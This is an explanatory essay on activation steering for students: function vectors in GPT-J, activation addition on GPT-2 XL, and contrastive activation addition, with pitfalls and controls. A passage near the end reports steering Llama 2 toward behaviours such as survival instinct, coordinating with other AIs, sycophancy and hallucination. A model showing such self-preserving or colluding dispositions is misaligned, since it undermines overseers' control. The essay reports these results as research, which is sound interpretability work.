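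*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) examined the gap between reading and steering further, across 12 tasks and six models. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to hidden states from earlier layers to see what the model would predict there. Steering often succeeded even when the logit lens could not recover the right answer at any intermediate layer, so a student's vector may work even if it decodes to nonsense. Nadaf's vectors were differences between averages rather than sums over selected heads, so the result supports Todd's only indirectly.

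Todd and colleagues also tried arithmetic with function vectors. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task "capital of the last country" should produce "Paris". They built a vector for it from three others:

v(last capital) = v(copy last) + v(first capital) − v(copy first)

This test used every query, including those the model gets wrong. On the capital-city task in GPT-J, the combined vector was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted in the usual way and 32% for a prompt with ten examples. But for antonyms of the last word, it was right only 7% of the time. The capital-city result was reversed in Llama 2 13B, where the combined vector was right 37% of the time and the ordinary one 73%. Composition works for some tasks in some models, and the paper gives no rule for predicting which.

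### What students reproduce, and how it goes wrong

Of these results, the exercises cover the layer average, the head search and the function vector. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall mentions a function that displays the model's completions on antonyms. McDougall also mentions generating several tokens, which the sentence tests need. The post gives no accuracy figures and does not mention decoding, composition or larger models. Students can best compare their antonym results with the paper's antonym scores of 24.3% for the layer average and 48.2% for the function vector, rather than with the better-known 57.5%, which is an average over six tasks.

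If the vector has no effect, the layer is the first thing to check. A sweep over all 28 layers should show the effect rising in the early and middle layers and almost disappearing near the top. If the vector has no effect at any layer, the token position may be wrong. When the code pads the shorter prompts in a batch on the right, their last position holds padding, and the average is meaningless. The scoring code can also check the wrong token, because " young" with a leading space is a different token from "young".

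If the rise is small, the function vector may include too few heads. In GPT-J, the gains level off at around ten heads for most tasks. The model may also have been unable to do the task. Todd and colleagues averaged only over prompts that GPT-J answered correctly, since a failed prompt may contain little information about the task.

Omitting the baseline causes the opposite error, making a result look better than it is. GPT-J averages 39.1% on shuffled prompts without any vector, so a vector that raises accuracy to 60% adds only about 21 points. A vector built from random heads is a useful second control, and Yin and Steinhardt included one.

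Finally, some answers scored as wrong are reasonable. Pham and colleagues read 41 failures on the antonym task and found that 26 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", or prefixes such as "un-" that could begin a valid antonym. Counting these as correct raised accuracy to 96%.

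## Steering GPT-2 XL with an activation vector

In the last part of the set, students change the topic or mood of free text. Success is harder to define here than in the antonym experiments, which have right answers that students can score automatically. The method is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed mainly on GPT-2 XL in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). It makes a steering vector from one pair of short prompts, with no training or search over attention heads.

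### From two prompts to a vector

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states that enter one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's states from the first's, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, which sets the strength.
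5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the scaled difference to its first few tokens at the same layer, and sample a continuation.

Let x(ℓ, i) be the hidden state that enters layer ℓ at position i of the new prompt, and let x₊ and x₋ be the corresponding states for the two contrasting prompts. With coefficient c, the steered state is:

x′(ℓ, i) = x(ℓ, i) + c · [x₊(ℓ, i) − x₋(ℓ, i)]

The steering vector is actually a short series of vectors, one for each position in the pair, so nothing is added to tokens beyond the pair's length. Turner's team counts layers from zero and adds the vector before the layer. To avoid an off-by-one error in nnsight, their "layer 6" should be read as the output of `h[5]`.

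For "Love" minus "Hate", the team used layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and a coefficient of 5. The tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" in two, so "Love" needs one space as padding. On the prompt "I hate you because", the positions line up as follows:

| Position | New prompt | Added (× 5) | Subtracted (× 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | I | Love | H |
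| 2 | hate | space | ate |
| 3 | you | | |
| 4 | because | | |

The team's software puts the marker at the start of every prompt. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the marker has the same state in both runs and the difference there is zero. Only "I" and "hate" change directly. The model predicts its next word from "because", which the vector affects only through attention heads in later layers that bring in information from the two altered tokens. Printing the tokens first is worthwhile because code that leaves out the marker shifts the whole table by one row.

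Without the vector, GPT-2 XL continued the prompt by writing that the other person was the most disgusting thing it had ever seen. With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The wedding example subtracts the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly", at layer 20 with a coefficient of 4. Given the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the unsteered model continued with "I'm sorry, I can't help you". In the steered continuation, the speaker says they will talk about the wedding in an episode of "Wedding Season". It is a little surprising that this works, because the two source sentences don't line up word for word. At the third position, for example, the code subtracts the activation for "not" from the one for "about".

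### How it differs from a function vector

| | Function vector in GPT-J | Steering vector in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Many prompts for one task | One pair of prompts |
| Contents | Mean outputs of ten selected heads | Difference between whole hidden states |
| Where to add it | Last token | First few tokens |
| Intended effect | The model performs a task | The topic or tone shifts |
| Scoring | Share of right answers | Word counts or human judgement |

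The positions differ for a practical reason. When Turner's team added a wedding vector at the end of the prompt, it affected the topic more strongly but broke the grammar. After "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which make sense after "wedding" but not after "said". A function vector avoids this problem because it comes from the last token of prompts where the next word should be an answer, and is added at the same kind of position.

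*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) gives early evidence that the two kinds of vector suit different jobs. It compares function vectors with in-context vectors, which also come from contrasting examples but are added at every layer and token. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, the function vector raised accuracy at capitalising words from 28.8% to 97.1%, while the best in-context vector reached 66.5%. The in-context vector did better at turning negative reviews into positive text, succeeding 86.5% of the time. The function vector succeeded 15.4% of the time, below the 23.8% without any vector.

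The method that scored 86.5% also made the text much more repetitive, and the researchers left the least fluent outputs out of the score. They also tested only two tasks of this kind. It is still plausible, as the researchers suggest, that a few heads carry a precise task such as capitalisation, while no small group of heads carries a change of tone. Adding the function vector at two middle layers, rather than at one layer a third of the way up, improved its results on tone by up to 21%, so its poor results came partly from settings chosen for other tasks.

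### Layer, coefficient, prompt pair and padding

The best layer depends on the measure. Turner and colleagues tested a simpler vector, "weddings" minus a space, and counted completions that contained wedding-related words. Layer 6 gave the highest share, more than 90%, compared with about 2% without steering. A student who only counted wedding words would therefore choose layer 6, but at layers up to about 8 the vector also made GPT-2 XL worse at predicting ordinary text about shipping. Between layers 10 and 17, it improved predictions of wedding text without affecting predictions of shipping text.

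The coefficient has to be large enough to affect the output. For "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20, the difference is about as large as the hidden states already there. The team used a coefficient of 10, so the vector makes up roughly 10/11 of the resulting state. GPT-2 rescales its hidden states before each layer processes them, so a huge coefficient doesn't produce huge numbers in later layers, but it crowds out information about the prompt. At a coefficient of 100, the wedding vector from layer 20 produced broken sentences, but the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000, and the team couldn't explain why.

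Small changes to the prompt pair can also remove the effect. "Love" minus a blank left the model insulting people, and "anger" minus "calm" in lower case did almost nothing. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. They also couldn't add a conditional rule, such as following the word "goose" with a scream.

In 2024, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to decompose the same anger and wedding vectors. Padding the shorter prompt had added two directions to the wedding vector that represented only spaces. Removing them improved the balance between steering and damage to the model, and got rid of the stray double spaces in the output. For anger, a single direction worked better than the full vector, but the obvious wedding directions worked worse than the original wedding vector.

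If the text doesn't change, the likely causes are a coefficient that is too small, a layer too near the top, or a pair that doesn't work. Incoherent text suggests a coefficient that is too large or an addition at the last token. Code that repeats the addition at every generation step can look like a bad coefficient. After the first pass, the model usually processes only the newest token, so the repeated addition changes the activations for each token the model has just written.

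### What would count as success

Striking samples are weak evidence, because sampled continuations vary and people remember the good ones. Turner's team picked the "so beautiful" completion from 30, and most of their other demonstrations were the best of three, which they disclosed. They fixed the sampling settings in advance, and the results still held under different settings chosen by an outside researcher who didn't know theirs. They also showed 11 of the 12 vectors they thought demonstrated something distinct. However, three of their examples failed on Llama 13B: the anger vector, one meant to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt.

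Testing a random vector as a control is more informative than producing a good sample. Turner's team added a random vector of the same size as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 and saw little change in the text. A random vector ten times larger, matching the anger vector they used for steering, did shift the output, although the text stayed coherent. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in the open model OLMo, where a random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. At the lower of these strengths, the chosen direction moved it 23.7 points more than the random one.

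Beating a random vector may not be enough to show that a vector's effect is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested *function vectors* of equal size. In Llama, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A student who tried only the random control in Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the target vector's effect was specific.

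An experimenter could test the wedding vector fairly by choosing the layer, coefficient and prompt pair on one prompt, then keeping them fixed for several new prompts. On the new prompts, they would generate 100 continuations under each of four conditions: no vector, the wedding vector, a random vector of the same size at each position, and an unrelated vector such as "Anger" minus "Calm", scaled to match. They would score every continuation for both topic and coherence, because the broken text at coefficient 100 mentions a wedding twice and would pass a word count alone. It would be reasonable to call the steering a success if the wedding vector produced much higher topic scores than both controls and the text stayed about as readable as without steering.

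A comparison with prompting tests whether the vector is useful. Turner's team compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Relative to the unmodified model, the vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding text and 0.994 on other text. The extra word multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, respectively. So the vector isn't equivalent to an extra word, and it does less harm to the model's predictions on other text. But someone who wanted text about weddings wouldn't write such a prompt, and a proper instruction would be harder to beat.

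### Averaging over many pairs

According to *Steering & function vectors*, ARENA's bonus section suggests contrastive activation addition as a follow-up. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, so that accidental differences between prompts tend to cancel out. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. For a set D of questions q with answers a₊ and a₋, the vector is the mean difference at the answer letter:

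v(ℓ) = (1/|D|) Σ [h(ℓ, q, a₊) − h(ℓ, q, a₋)], summed over the questions in D

They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, rather than at the first few. The table below gives their results for Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 13, on 50 new questions per behaviour. Each figure is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and "prompt" means a system prompt with instructions to show it.

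| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

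Steering beat the prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two was best on five. For sycophancy and refusal, the prompt alone was best. Sycophancy hardly changed, and steering alone slightly lowered it. As in GPT-2 XL, large multipliers made free text worse.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show that scores based on answer letters can reflect a preference for a letter rather than for its meaning. They built vectors from questions where A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that encoded a judgement should then have favoured that judgement's new letter. When A became "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering raised the preference for the old letter by 3.00 on a log-probability scale and lowered the preference for the intended judgement by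 0.33. Steering favoured the old letters over the intended judgements under all five reassignments. On another dataset, about everyday social rules, the vectors followed the meaning instead.

The problem appeared mainly in later layers, so it may affect Panickssery's vectors less. Panickssery and colleagues also tested free text, where there are no answer letters to follow. Still, anyone repeating the multiple-choice experiment should make A and B each the target answer about half the time and read some open-ended answers.

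Using many pairs also lets a student check, before generating any text, whether steering is likely to be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. A student can test for this by comparing each pair's difference with the average, but not with Turner's method, which uses only one pair.

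### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by further training. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions and found that adding a steering vector pushed three of the seven behaviours further in both directions. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two GPUs, while making a vector took less than five minutes on one. For sycophancy, the effect of steering carried over from multiple-choice questions to free text, but the effect of fine-tuning didn't.

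Results on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, are less favourable to steering. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and methods that edit hidden states generally trailed both. Sparse autoencoders did poorly even against simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the result for sparse autoencoders. They chose and labelled the directions in a better way, which brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute.

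Asking is the obvious first thing to try when getting a modern chat model to discuss weddings. GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions, so a request influences its output less and an activation vector can help more.
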